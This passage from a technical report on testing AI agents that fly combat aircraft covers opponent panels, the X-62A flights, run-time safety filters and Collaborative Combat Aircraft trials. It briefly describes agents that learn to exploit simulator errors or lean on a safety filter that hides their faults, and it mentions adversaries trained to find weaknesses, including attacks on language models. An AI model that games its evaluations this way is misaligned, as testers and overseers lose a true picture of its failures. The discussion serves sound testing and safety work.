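A fixed panel of opponents takes the fewest resources. Lockheed Martin's 13 versions fought 3,900 episodes, at most 325 hours of simulated flight. The starting positions can come from an ordinary test design. If the testers drop target turn rate, which the opponent now decides, running the 12-test covering array against four opponents takes 48 fights. The results apply only to those opponents, and the plan should report each one separately because an average can hide an opponent that always beats the agent. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent wins at least 95 percent of fights against one opponent, the team needs 59 wins in a row from randomly drawn starts. The testers must also keep the panel from the developers, or the agent will be trained against it.

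Training produces older versions and practice partners that are easy to keep. Lockheed Martin used 30 such opponents in addition to self-play. Testing a new version against all of them can show whether it can no longer beat an opponent that earlier versions beat. The results are weak evidence of how it would perform against outside opponents, because agents from the same training process tend to share blind spots, as Lockheed Martin's shooters probably did.

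Training an opponent against the frozen agent takes more computing time. Lockheed Martin trained three networks to fly the aircraft, which took up to a month each, and a fourth to choose among them, which took a week. The total was at most about 97 days on one large cloud machine. If the ratios from the robot and Go experiments carried over, an adversary would take between 3 and 25 machine-days, and the team would need a new one after each retraining. A win proves that the agent has a weakness and gives the team a recording of it, but a failure to win proves little. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the adversaries did badly against the versions of the Go program they had trained against, yet the last adversary beat all of those versions. Training several adversaries from different starting points is better than one long run. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trained attackers against language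 models, found that they tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks unless they faced many different defenders. The plan should state the training budget, because readers can't interpret "no adversary won" without knowing how much training the adversaries had.

Human pilots are the scarcest opponents, and a handful of fights against them cannot establish that an agent has a high win rate. They are useful because they can judge whether the agent's winning tactics would work outside the simulator, and can try ideas that no training process produced. They can also try to reproduce the attacks a trained adversary has found, as Go experts did when they learned the ring attack and beat several superhuman programs with it. If a pilot in a simulator can fly an adversary's winning manoeuvre, exploiting the weakness doesn't require a machine's reactions, and the team has a specific test point to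 consider for live engagements with a crewed F-16.

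## The X-62A flights and staged testing inside enforced limits

An agent first fought a crewed F-16 in the air in September 2023, flying the X-62A in dogfights over Edwards. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and one of the programme's safety pilots, told The Air Current that every flight test of the agents was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. In the same interview he called the agents "completely unproven robots". The tests could still be low risk because other systems and people on board could take control of the aircraft from the agent.

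### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. Two programmes shared the aircraft for 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Agents from the laboratory's own programme fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Agents from DARPA's programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), dogfought simulated opponents controlled by other agents. Because the opponents were simulated, the X-62A could manoeuvre hard without risking a collision with them.

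Four developers supplied the ACE agents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Each flight included many test points, with different starting conditions, opponents and simulated weapons. DARPA had planned to fly a smaller aircraft first, and skipping that stage saved a year or more. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports a total of more than 17 hours under an agent's control. If all those hours came from the 12 flights, they averaged about 85 minutes each.

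The opponents in 2023 were real, piloted F-16s. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a build-up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose passes. This order makes sense if the main hazard is a collision. The human pilot behind the agent largely controls the distance between the aircraft when the agent is defending, the agent controls it when attacking, and both aircraft close it at once in a nose-to-nose pass.

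The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is presumably their combined speed. If they were flying straight at each other, they would close that gap in 1.1 seconds, too little time for a safety pilot to notice a mistake and correct it. If the gap was sideways as they passed, an agent turning towards the other aircraft at 5 g would need about five seconds to close it. The safety of a pass therefore depends as much on its geometry as on the closest distance.

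Kohler gives a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Kohler's account and Lockheed Martin (2024) both suggest that the 21 flights include the dogfights, but neither confirms it. Kohler gives the total straight after describing the path from the first installation of agents to the dogfights, and Lockheed Martin lists the changed lines and the first dogfight as achievements of the same period of less than a year. If the total also includes all 12 flights of December 2022, only nine remain for 2023.

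The team changed an average of about 4,800 lines of code per flight, so the flights tested a series of systems, and it would be a mistake to pool them as 21 trials of one agent. The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much the agents' behaviour changed, because a developer can retrain a network without editing any code.

During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent, according to Kohler. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's manager at DARPA, told reporters that the results were classified, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In May 2024, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His flight is evidence of how much the Air Force trusted the safety arrangements, not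 of how well the agent fights.

### The layers around the agent

Several layers of protection can keep an agent's bad decision from causing an accident. The table lists five, taken from the X-62A and from a plan for a later test, so not every flight had all of them.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Before the flight | Lets the team reject an agent or a scenario that proves unsafe |
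| Training rules | During an engagement | End the engagement when an aircraft breaks a rule |
| Run-time assurance | Continuously in flight | Changes or replaces an unsafe command |
| Safety trips | When the aircraft approaches one of over 200 limits | Disconnect the agent, steady the aircraft and hand it to the pilot |
| Safety pilot | At any time | Takes control |

Simulation and training rules reduce how often the agent gets into dangerous situations. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the four ACE developers, describes near-zero safety violations as a top priority. It also mentions strict criteria for calling "knock it off", the radio call that ends an engagement, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. An aircraft descending from that height at 500 feet per second has 20 seconds before it reaches sea level.

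The safety trips are much older than the agents. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, when the aircraft was used to imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the school left it unchanged when it upgraded the computers in 2022. Gray said that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. The limits therefore have to be set well inside what the airframe can survive, to leave room for recovery.

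A trip works the same way whichever agent is flying. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips let its team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising airworthiness problems. Changes to safety-critical code in a conventional flight-control program would normally require much more checking before the next flight.

### Deriving requirements from unsafe commands

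*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) works out what each safety layer must do and how to test it for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a Learjet, into formation with a crewed leader. A filter checks the network's commands and changes any that would bring the two aircraft too close or take the wingman outside its permitted airspace. The safety trips and a safety pilot back up the filter.

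The analysis has five steps:

1. List the losses that nobody will accept. Hobbs and colleagues name five, from death or injury to a failed mission.
2. List the hazards that can lead to them. There are six, including too little separation, loss of control and loss of the test data.
3. Draw every signal that passes between the network, the filter, the trips, the people and the airframe.
4. Ask how each signal could be unsafe. Its sender might send it when it should not, fail to send it, send it too early or too late, or keep sending it for the wrong length of time.
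5. Find a possible cause for each unsafe signal and write a requirement that prevents or catches it.

| Unsafe signal | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a turn that brings the aircraft too close | Training took no account of safety limits | Penalise unsafe behaviour in training, run the filter during training, or both |
| The network's command arrives late | Its timing has drifted from that of the airframe and filter | Synchronise all three, for example with one clock |
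| The filter sends an unsafe speed command | The filter uses feet per second and the receiver expects knots | Use the same units at both ends |
| The filter fails to protect the aircraft | Someone switched it off and on again when the aircraft was already too close | Check the distance and warn the crew before it restarts |
| The safety pilot takes over too early | The pilot does not know the automatic limits well | Include the limits in the briefing before every test |

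Each requirement leads to a test. For the fourth row, engineers can switch off the filter in a simulator, move the two aircraft too close together and check that the crew gets a warning before the filter restarts. Tests like this have a known correct result, unlike most tests of the agent's tactics.

The method is useful for neural networks because analysts don't have to predict what the network will do. They assume that its command may be wrong, late or missing, and ask what the rest of the aircraft does next. But they can find only the causes they think of, and the analysis gives no probabilities. Hobbs and colleagues describe their requirements as early work that may have good alternatives.

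Some rules depend too much on circumstances to be enforced automatically. Within 500 feet, for example, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail, and the wingman should fly no higher than the leader so that the safety pilot can see it. Staying in the leader's jet wash can cause loss of control, but crossing it quickly may do no harm. Hobbs and colleagues would use these rules as penalties in training and leave the safety pilot to enforce them in flight.

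The planned tests also build up in stages. The leader can be a computer simulation, then a person in a ground simulator, and finally a real aircraft. Separate tests of the filter use a scripted controller in place of the network. This is sensible because the filter acts only on bad commands, which a good agent may seldom give but a script can produce every time by flying straight at the boundary.

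Hobbs and colleagues leave open how much room there should be between the filter's limits and the safety trips. If there is too little, small errors will set off the trips and end many test points early. Widening the gap means the agent can use less of the aircraft's performance, so the team learns less about how it flies near the aircraft's limits.

### How a control barrier function works

The filter in Have Leash needs a rule for recognising an unsafe command. It cannot wait until the aircraft reaches a limit, because a diving jet needs time and height to pull out. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the aircraft may approach. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. Let h be a safety margin that is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. It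 is a control barrier function if, from every safe state, some available command satisfies

dh/dt > −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A controller that always keeps dh/dt at or above −α(h) can never take the aircraft past the limit.

For an altitude floor, h can be the height above the floor. If α(h) is 0.1h per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, up to 10 feet per second at 100 feet above, and not at all at the floor. If the agent's command obeys this rule, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that does.

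An aircraft can turn and pull only so hard, which can make the rule impossible to obey. In the example, an aircraft descending as fast as the rule permits at 1,000 feet needs about 0.3 g more than in level flight to slow its descent. If α(h) were h per second, the rule would permit a descent of 1,000 feet per second at that height, and obeying it would then take about 31 g, more than any crewed aircraft could manage. Molnar and colleagues leave limits on the controls out of their formal guarantee and tested their filters only in simulation.

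The Guardrails system, which the X-62A tested in September 2024, gets around this problem by calculating the margin from a manoeuvre that the aircraft can perform. As *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* explains, the system repeatedly does the following:

1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, which is a level 180-degree turn in the shorter direction.
2. It takes h to be the smallest margin to any limit during that turn. If the aircraft could not finish the turn within a fixed time, h is negative.
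3. It blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes, and λ stays at 1 if h falls below zero. In the invented example below, β is 0.01 per foot, the pilot commands 0.4 g to push the nose down, and the backup manoeuvre commands 1.3 g. In roughly level flight with the wings level, a command below 1 g curves the flight path downwards and one above 1 g curves it upwards.

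| Smallest margin during the backup turn | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.007 | 0.41 g |
| 100 feet | 0.37 | 0.73 g |
| 40 feet | 0.67 | 1.00 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 1.30 g |

The pilot has nearly full control at 500 feet and none at zero, where the backup manoeuvre controls the aircraft. The core of the safety proof is that this manoeuvre keeps the aircraft within its limits from there, as step 1 established. Blending also needs much less calculation than searching for the closest safe command, which matters because the aircraft's simplified model has eight variables.

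The proof covers that simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind, assumes that the nose points exactly along the flight path, and represents the response to each command as a simple delay. The guarantee applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that these simplifications hold.

### Fourteen attempts to break the limits

The Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot gave all the commands, and no neural agent took part. The pilot tried to break the limits, which tested the filter better than ordinary flying would have.

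| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The aircraft exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | Flew at the ceiling, then at the floor | It stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
| A boundary on the ground map | Flew at the boundary, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | It turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross |
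| Boundary and floor | Approached both together with the nose about 5 degrees down | It crossed neither |
| Boundary, floor and g | Attacked them repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | It crossed neither the boundary nor the floor, with slight excesses of g |

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* counts all 14 test points as successes, although the aircraft slightly exceeded the g limit in some of them. The paper explains that Guardrails limited the g it commanded on the assumption that the aircraft would never overshoot a command, but the real aircraft did. Engineers could fix this with a wider margin or a better model.

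The bobbing is harder to remove. Near a limit, λ rose and fell quickly, so control moved back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. A larger λ would steady the aircraft but leave the pilot with less control. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. Guardrails did not control airspeed, which drops in a hard turn. The filter could therefore in principle keep the aircraft within one limit while bringing it closer to another that it does not monitor, though the safety trips still covered that case.

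The sample is also small. Even if the 14 successful test points had been drawn at random from the conditions of use, they would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 19 percent. The case for Guardrails rests mainly on the proof, and the flights check whether the model was good enough. The lead author, Andrew Singletary, runs 3Laws, which develops this type of safety system, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

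The paper's introduction claims that Guardrails can supervise AI controllers as well as people. The mathematics does not depend on who gives the command, but an agent could still behave differently in the loop. When the filter changes a command, the aircraft does not respond as the agent learned to expect. An agent that never trained with the filter may then face observations unlike any in its training while the aircraft is close to a limit. Two of the Have Leash objectives address this by testing one network trained with the filter and another trained without it.

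The paper describes its flights as probably the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. If so, the 2023 dogfights cannot have depended on this kind of filter.

### A missile, an infrared sensor and another developer's agent

Three later campaigns gave agents new tasks. In Have Remy, late in 2025, the crew received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the agent took evasive action without the pilot's help (Defense One, 2026). Because no missile was in the air, the flight tested the evasion but not a sensor's ability to detect a launch. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* gives a total of more than 100 test points. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agent pulled just under 6 g, the aircraft's limit in these tests, and stayed above its minimum speeds without pilot intervention.

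In Have Remy, Lockheed Martin trained the agent on billions of simulated missions, student test pilots tried it in a detailed F-16 simulator, and then it flew. During the flights, monitoring software compared the agent's behaviour with its simulated behaviour, which can give the crew the expected results that build-up requires. It is less clear how the team used this comparison, and The Aviationist could not tell whether the campaign alternated repeatedly between training and flight or went through the stages once.

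In April 2026, during HAVE HEAT, an infrared pod tracked a live T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which flew the intercept. A year earlier, Search had noted that the X-62A did not yet work with real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts in eight flights but does not define success or describe how the starting conditions varied.

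If those 27 intercepts had been random draws with no failures, they would support a failure rate below 10.5 percent. In the six-factor example, they could have covered at most 27 of the 729 cells, or 3.7 percent. They are good evidence that an agent can fly an intercept on real infrared data, but weak evidence of how often it would fail.

HAVE HOLIDAYS ran in parallel. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the team installed an agent from a third-party developer and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Kohler does not say whether these rules use the Guardrails method. All ground testing for the two campaigns took three months, which is quick for a new sensor and a new developer's agent. The independent safety layers probably helped, since the team did not have to prove that the agents were safe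 without those layers. The next upgrade will add a radar, which will widen the range of sensor conditions that testers must consider.

### Where flight differed from simulation

All these campaigns used simulation to prepare the agent, so differences between simulation and flight are among the most useful results they could produce, but the published accounts describe them only briefly. Hefron said the December 2022 flights showed "some differences" from simulated results and no major problems. DARPA did not specify in its announcement whether the differences were in the aircraft's response, the sensors or the agents' tactics. Lockheed Martin claims robust transfer from simulation to flight for Have Remy, but its account includes no measure of how closely the two matched.

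In the Guardrails flights, the measured g rose above the commanded g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The difference was only a fraction of a g, but with a neural agent in control, small differences like this could build up over an engagement.

When flight results differed from simulation in Have Remy, Lockheed Martin recreated the flight behaviour in simulation, corrected the agent and flew again within hours. This is a good way to improve an agent, but once engineers have adjusted the simulator to reproduce a flight, its agreement with that flight no longer shows that it can predict the next one. To check its predictions, the team needs some new test points that were not used in the adjustment.

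### What enforced limits establish

The argument for testing an agent inside enforced limits is that the team only has to show that the filter, the trips and the safety pilot will stop the agent in time, not that the agent itself is safe. These safeguards are simpler to analyse than a neural network, and the evidence for them still applies when the agent changes. For flight safety, the argument is largely sound, and the X-62A's record supports it.

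Layered protection depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command on 1 flight in 10, the filter misses 1 dangerous command in 100, and the trips miss 1 in 1,000 of those that get past the filter. Then on one flight in a million, only the pilot can prevent an accident. But in the Have Leash design, the network, filter and trips all get the aircraft's state from the same airframe systems. If a sensor fault on 1 flight in 10,000 caused all three to fail, the risk would be about 100 times higher. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot for such faults, because a person can compare the instruments with the view outside.

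The limits also have to cover the hazard in question. As Hobbs and colleagues describe them, the trips monitor the aircraft's own state, such as its speed, g and angle to the airflow, but not its distance from another aircraft. They would therefore not prevent a collision between two jets that are both flying normally. In a close pass, the planned geometry, the pilots and any filter have to prevent a collision.

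Enforced limits don't test whether the agent fights well. In the six-factor example, the agent fails in only one of the 729 cells, where the target closes slowly and barely turns and the other four conditions for failure also hold. Such an intercept need not bring the aircraft near a limit. If the agent flew one intercept in every cell, it would miss one target, but the trips might never act, in which case a team that judged the agent by its safety record would not find the failure.

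The limits also reduce the part of the envelope that the team can learn about from flight. With a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, flights provide no evidence about fighting at 5,000 feet. If the lowest third of the altitude range in the example lay below the minimum, the team could not fly 243 of the 729 cells. An agent that later went into service with a lower limit would have been tested in those conditions only in simulation.

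A filter's override can also hide an agent's fault, a problem Hobbs and colleagues do not raise. Suppose an agent commands a dive through the altitude floor in 1 intercept out of 10, and the filter corrects the dive each time so smoothly that the agent still completes the intercept. The agent would get a perfect score, and its recorded flight paths could look the same as those of an agent that never made the mistake. The team would see the difference only if it compared the commands before and after the filter.

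Training can make this worse. If the filter runs during training and the agent is not penalised when the filter corrects its commands, the agent gets little training signal to avoid the limit. It may come to depend on the filter, and would then perform differently if the aircraft in service had a different one. The requirement to penalise unsafe behaviour reduces this risk, provided the developers base the penalty on the agent's original command, not the corrected one.

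Safety trips hide faults in a different way, because they end the test point before anyone can see the outcome. If 30 of 100 intercepts end in a trip and the other 70 succeed, the agent's success rate without the trips could be anywhere from 70 to 100 percent. A team that leaves out the interrupted runs would report 100 percent. The plan should specify before the first flight how the team will count these runs, and it should require the team to report the number of trips and overrides as separate results. Kohler's statement that the pilots never used the safety switch in the dogfights, for example, does not cover automatic trips.

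The Have Leash requirements already cover most of the data needed to find hidden faults. The aircraft must record the network's inputs and outputs, and separately the filter's inputs, outputs and whether it was active. Hobbs and colleagues ask for this because a flight is wasted if its data is lost. A team could also use these recordings to restart the simulator from just before each override, with the filter off, and see how the intercept would have ended.

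A team can also observe the agent's uncorrected behaviour in flight if another layer of protection can replace the filter. The Test Pilot School did something similar in 2015 in a project called Have Raider, which used the same aircraft with a conventional controller. The automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision. With a neural agent, this arrangement would let the team see every dangerous command and its effects until the pilot intervened, but the crew would have one fewer automatic layer of protection.

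## Collaborative Combat Aircraft and tests repeated as software changes

Pilots on board the X-62A could take over from its agents. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) have nobody on board, so only software or a person on a radio link can stop a bad command. These jets will fly alongside crewed fighters and take on some of the pilots' risk. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A, and both types went into production in June 2026.

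A third type, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, is at a much earlier stage. The company paid for it, according to AVweb's *Northrop Talon Blue Makes First Autonomous Flight*, and on its first autonomous flight the aircraft taxied, took off, manoeuvred and landed. *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force had not given Northrop Grumman a CCA contract by early October 2026.

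### Aircraft from one company, software from another

The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that runs the mission. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) lists six companies that may supply the software. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing in the first of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force plans to name one main supplier by summer 2027. All six must use a government-owned set of standard interfaces so the software can move from one type of aircraft to another.

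This arrangement adds to the testers' work. Three software packages on two types of aircraft make six combinations, and every new version of a package adds two more. The interfaces can ensure that a command arrives in the right format, but the two aircraft may still respond to it differently. A good result on the YFQ-44A is therefore only partial evidence of how the same software will perform on the YFQ-42A.

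The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for "a combat capability aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". This is a sensible way to make suppliers listen to crews, but a poor substitute for measuring the failure rate, because ten good flights are too few for a crew to tell a 1 percent failure rate from a 5 percent one.

*Northrop's Talon Prototype Gets Air Force MDS Designation* (Edwards, 2025) describes three parts of testing. The companies run developmental tests, a team at Edwards Air Force Base makes an independent assessment, and the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada tests the aircraft in operational conditions.

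On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for this aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. YFQ-42A flights stopped, then resumed after safety reviews and software changes. In Defense Daily's *YFQ-42A Dark Merlin Resumes Flight Tests for CCA Program*, the Air Force said the programme as a whole had not paused.

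The explanation points to ordinary flight-control software, not a neural network. That software still matters when testing an agent, because the autopilot carries out the agent's commands. After a change to the autopilot, the same command may move the aircraft differently, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

### What the aircraft did in 2026

Shield AI's Hivemind software first flew on the YFQ-44A in February. The test points covered some initial behaviours and mid-flight changes to the mission, according to *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026).

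In July, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120 missile at a target that existed only in software. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) describes the steps leading up to the shot. The team first flew the aircraft with inert missiles to measure its handling, then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon before releasing one. Because the target was digital, the shot could show that the release and the data link worked but not how the missile would find a real aircraft. A human operator decides whether to release any weapon. On 1 December, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* that the YFQ-42A had fired its first AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, also at a digital target.

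Also in July, the Experimental Operations Unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for a multi-day exercise. Much of it was ground work. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), crews serviced, refuelled, armed and relaunched the aircraft, which also flew near crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios. The Air Force's independent operational testers collected data under a new rapid process. Their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, told MeriTalk that such exercises can supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process".

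Two flights in October tested the mission software more directly. In one, an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, whose onboard software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, ExecutiveGov reports. In the other, on 26 October, several CCAs flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft flew or what type they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The company told Defense Daily that Hivemind ran both flights, in *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

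At the start of December, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) quotes the unit's director of operations as expecting a small first step. There were no results to report by 3 December.

These flights show that the aircraft and software can do certain things at least once. The announcements don't give the number of attempts, any failures or the range of starting conditions, so nobody outside the programme can calculate a failure rate from them.

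### How much of the software is learned

How much of the CCA mission software comes from training is not public. The accounts of the F-22 flight mention only "onboard autonomy software". Shield AI says Hivemind can route around moving obstacles and coordinate tactics with other aircraft, but hand-written planning code can also do both. The company supplied neural agents for the X-62A, so it has the experience to use one here, but that is weak evidence that it has done so.

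The answer would change the test plan. Search points out that an agent could do anything from choosing targets to moving the stick and throttle. If a network only ranks targets and ordinary code flies the aircraft, testers can read and test that code by ordinary methods and use the harder methods only for the ranking. If a network chooses every manoeuvre, testers can't separate the network from the ordinary code as easily. Until the Air Force publishes more, the CCA flights are evidence about testing autonomous aircraft in general, not about testing neural networks.

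The evidence is clearer for two other aircraft. On 25 July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory flew a neural agent on an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie for about three hours over the Gulf of Mexico. The agent solved an air combat "challenge problem" that the Air Force did not describe, according to The Drive's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control*. Before the flight, the agent had gone through millions of hours of simulation, ten flights on the X-62A and ground tests with XQ-58A hardware.

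In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the software company Helsing announced that Centaur, Helsing's agent, had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft against targets beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the target was a real Gripen D.

For a test planner, the main difference between the two campaigns is whether the aircraft carried a pilot. The Gripen E had one who could take over, so its team could put a new agent straight into a front-line fighter. Because the XQ-58A had no pilot, the ten X-62A flights were useful for watching the laboratory's agent in the air with a safety pilot before it flew an aircraft without one. The Gripen flights also included a real opponent. No failure rate is public for either campaign, and the three Gripen flights would be too few to give a useful one.

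### Dividing tests between simulation and flight

The XQ-58A agent went through several kinds of test, each costing more than simulation alone. The Navy has added another kind in a demonstration at Point Mugu, California, where Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones. Under the command of a virtual F/A-18, the drones defended patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes the drones as a cheaper stand-in for operational aircraft.

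A test's fidelity is how closely it matches reality. A stand-in aircraft flies in real wind with real radio delays but has a different airframe, while a good simulator of the YFQ-44A models the correct airframe in simulated wind. The stand-in's fidelity is therefore not simply halfway between simulation and flight, and planners have to ask which differences matter for the requirement they are testing.

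Multi-fidelity planning is a way of choosing which kind of test to run next. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, present a method from Purdue University:

1. List the requirements, and for each one estimate the probability P that the system meets it in service.
2. List the available simulations and give each a cost, calculated by multiplying three cost terms together.
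3. Measure the uncertainty about each requirement by its entropy, H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).
4. Run the test with the highest utility, which balances the expected fall in entropy against cost.
5. Update P by Bayes' rule, and repeat until H is below 0.01.

Entropy is 1 when P is 50 percent and 0 when the team is certain either way. A value of 0.01 means the team is slightly more than 99.9 percent sure that the system meets the requirement, or equally sure that it doesn't.

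Seif and colleagues tested the method on a network that finds vehicles in video from a car driving through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain and working with a random quarter of the view blocked. The method reduced the cost of testing by 41 percent and covered a broader range of simulations.

That is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about aircraft. The method was used only to choose among simulations, so it wasn't tested on deciding whether a flight was worth its cost. One requirement was an average confidence above 80 percent in the network's vehicle predictions, which a network can meet even when its predictions are wrong.

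An invented example shows how the method would work with flights. Suppose a team thinks an agent has a 50 percent chance of meeting a requirement, a 40 percent chance of having a fault that the simulator reproduces, and a 10 percent chance of having one that it does not. Either kind of fault makes half of all tests fail, except that simulated tests never reveal the second kind. A simulated test costs 1 unit and a flight costs 100. Utility is the expected fall in entropy per unit of cost.

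At first, a simulated test has a utility of about 0.24 and a flight about 0.003, so the team starts with simulation. After n simulated passes,

P = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1)

This rises towards 83 percent but never exceeds it. After nine passes, another simulated test would gain so little that a flight is better value. The table shows how many tests it takes to bring the entropy below 0.01 if all of them pass.

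| Plan | Simulated tests | Flights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights only | 0 | 11 | 1,100 |
| Highest utility first | 9 | 8 | 809 |
| Highest utility first, wrongly assuming that the simulator reproduces every fault | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The mixed plan costs 26 percent less than flights alone. The last plan costs almost nothing, but its team would be over 99.9 percent confident when it should be about 83 percent confident. The method depends on an accurate 10 percent figure, which teams have to determine by comparing the simulator with real flights because they cannot get it from simulated tests alone.

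### How flight data correct a simulator

After the YFQ-44A's missile release, General Dale White said that it let the programme validate its digital models with real data. In the simplest form of this, engineers fly a point, simulate the same point and adjust a constant, such as the drag of a missile under the wing, until the two agree. If no constant explains the difference, they can add a correction:

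flight result = simulated result + d(x) + e

Here x is the set of flight conditions, d(x) is the simulator's error under those conditions and e is random scatter. A Gaussian process, the surrogate model described earlier, can estimate d(x). The estimate has little uncertainty near the flown points and more uncertainty farther away, so the team can see where it has too little flight data to correct the simulator reliably.

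A simulator that has been adjusted to match a flight measurement can still be wrong, because two errors may cancel. In steady level flight, drag is roughly av² + b/v², where v is the speed, av² is the resistance of the airframe and b/v² is the drag from producing lift. Suppose a crew flies at one speed, called 1 for convenience, and measures a drag of 2 units. Two simulators with different values of a and b can both match that measurement.

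| Speed | Drag with a = 1, b = 1 | Drag with a = 1.5, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 6.13 |

The team would learn which simulator is right from one flight at speed 0.5, but not from repeating the flight at speed 1 a hundred times. It should therefore fly where the plausible simulators' predictions differ most.

Drag is an easy case because its equation has only two unknown constants. No such equation describes what an agent will do. Suppose the failing cell in the six-factor example comes from a sensor effect missing from the simulator, which therefore predicts a pass in all 729 cells. A crew that flew 27 different cells at random would have a 96 percent chance of missing the failing cell and seeing every flight match the simulator. The team could then fairly claim that the simulator is right in most of the envelope, but not that it is right in any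 particular unflown cell.

A team that validates a simulator should therefore state which response it validated and over what region. Validating a simulator for fuel use does not show that it models false radar contacts correctly. A simulator that is accurate in the states a human pilot visits may also be inaccurate in those the agent visits, especially if the agent has learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

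### What survives when the weights change

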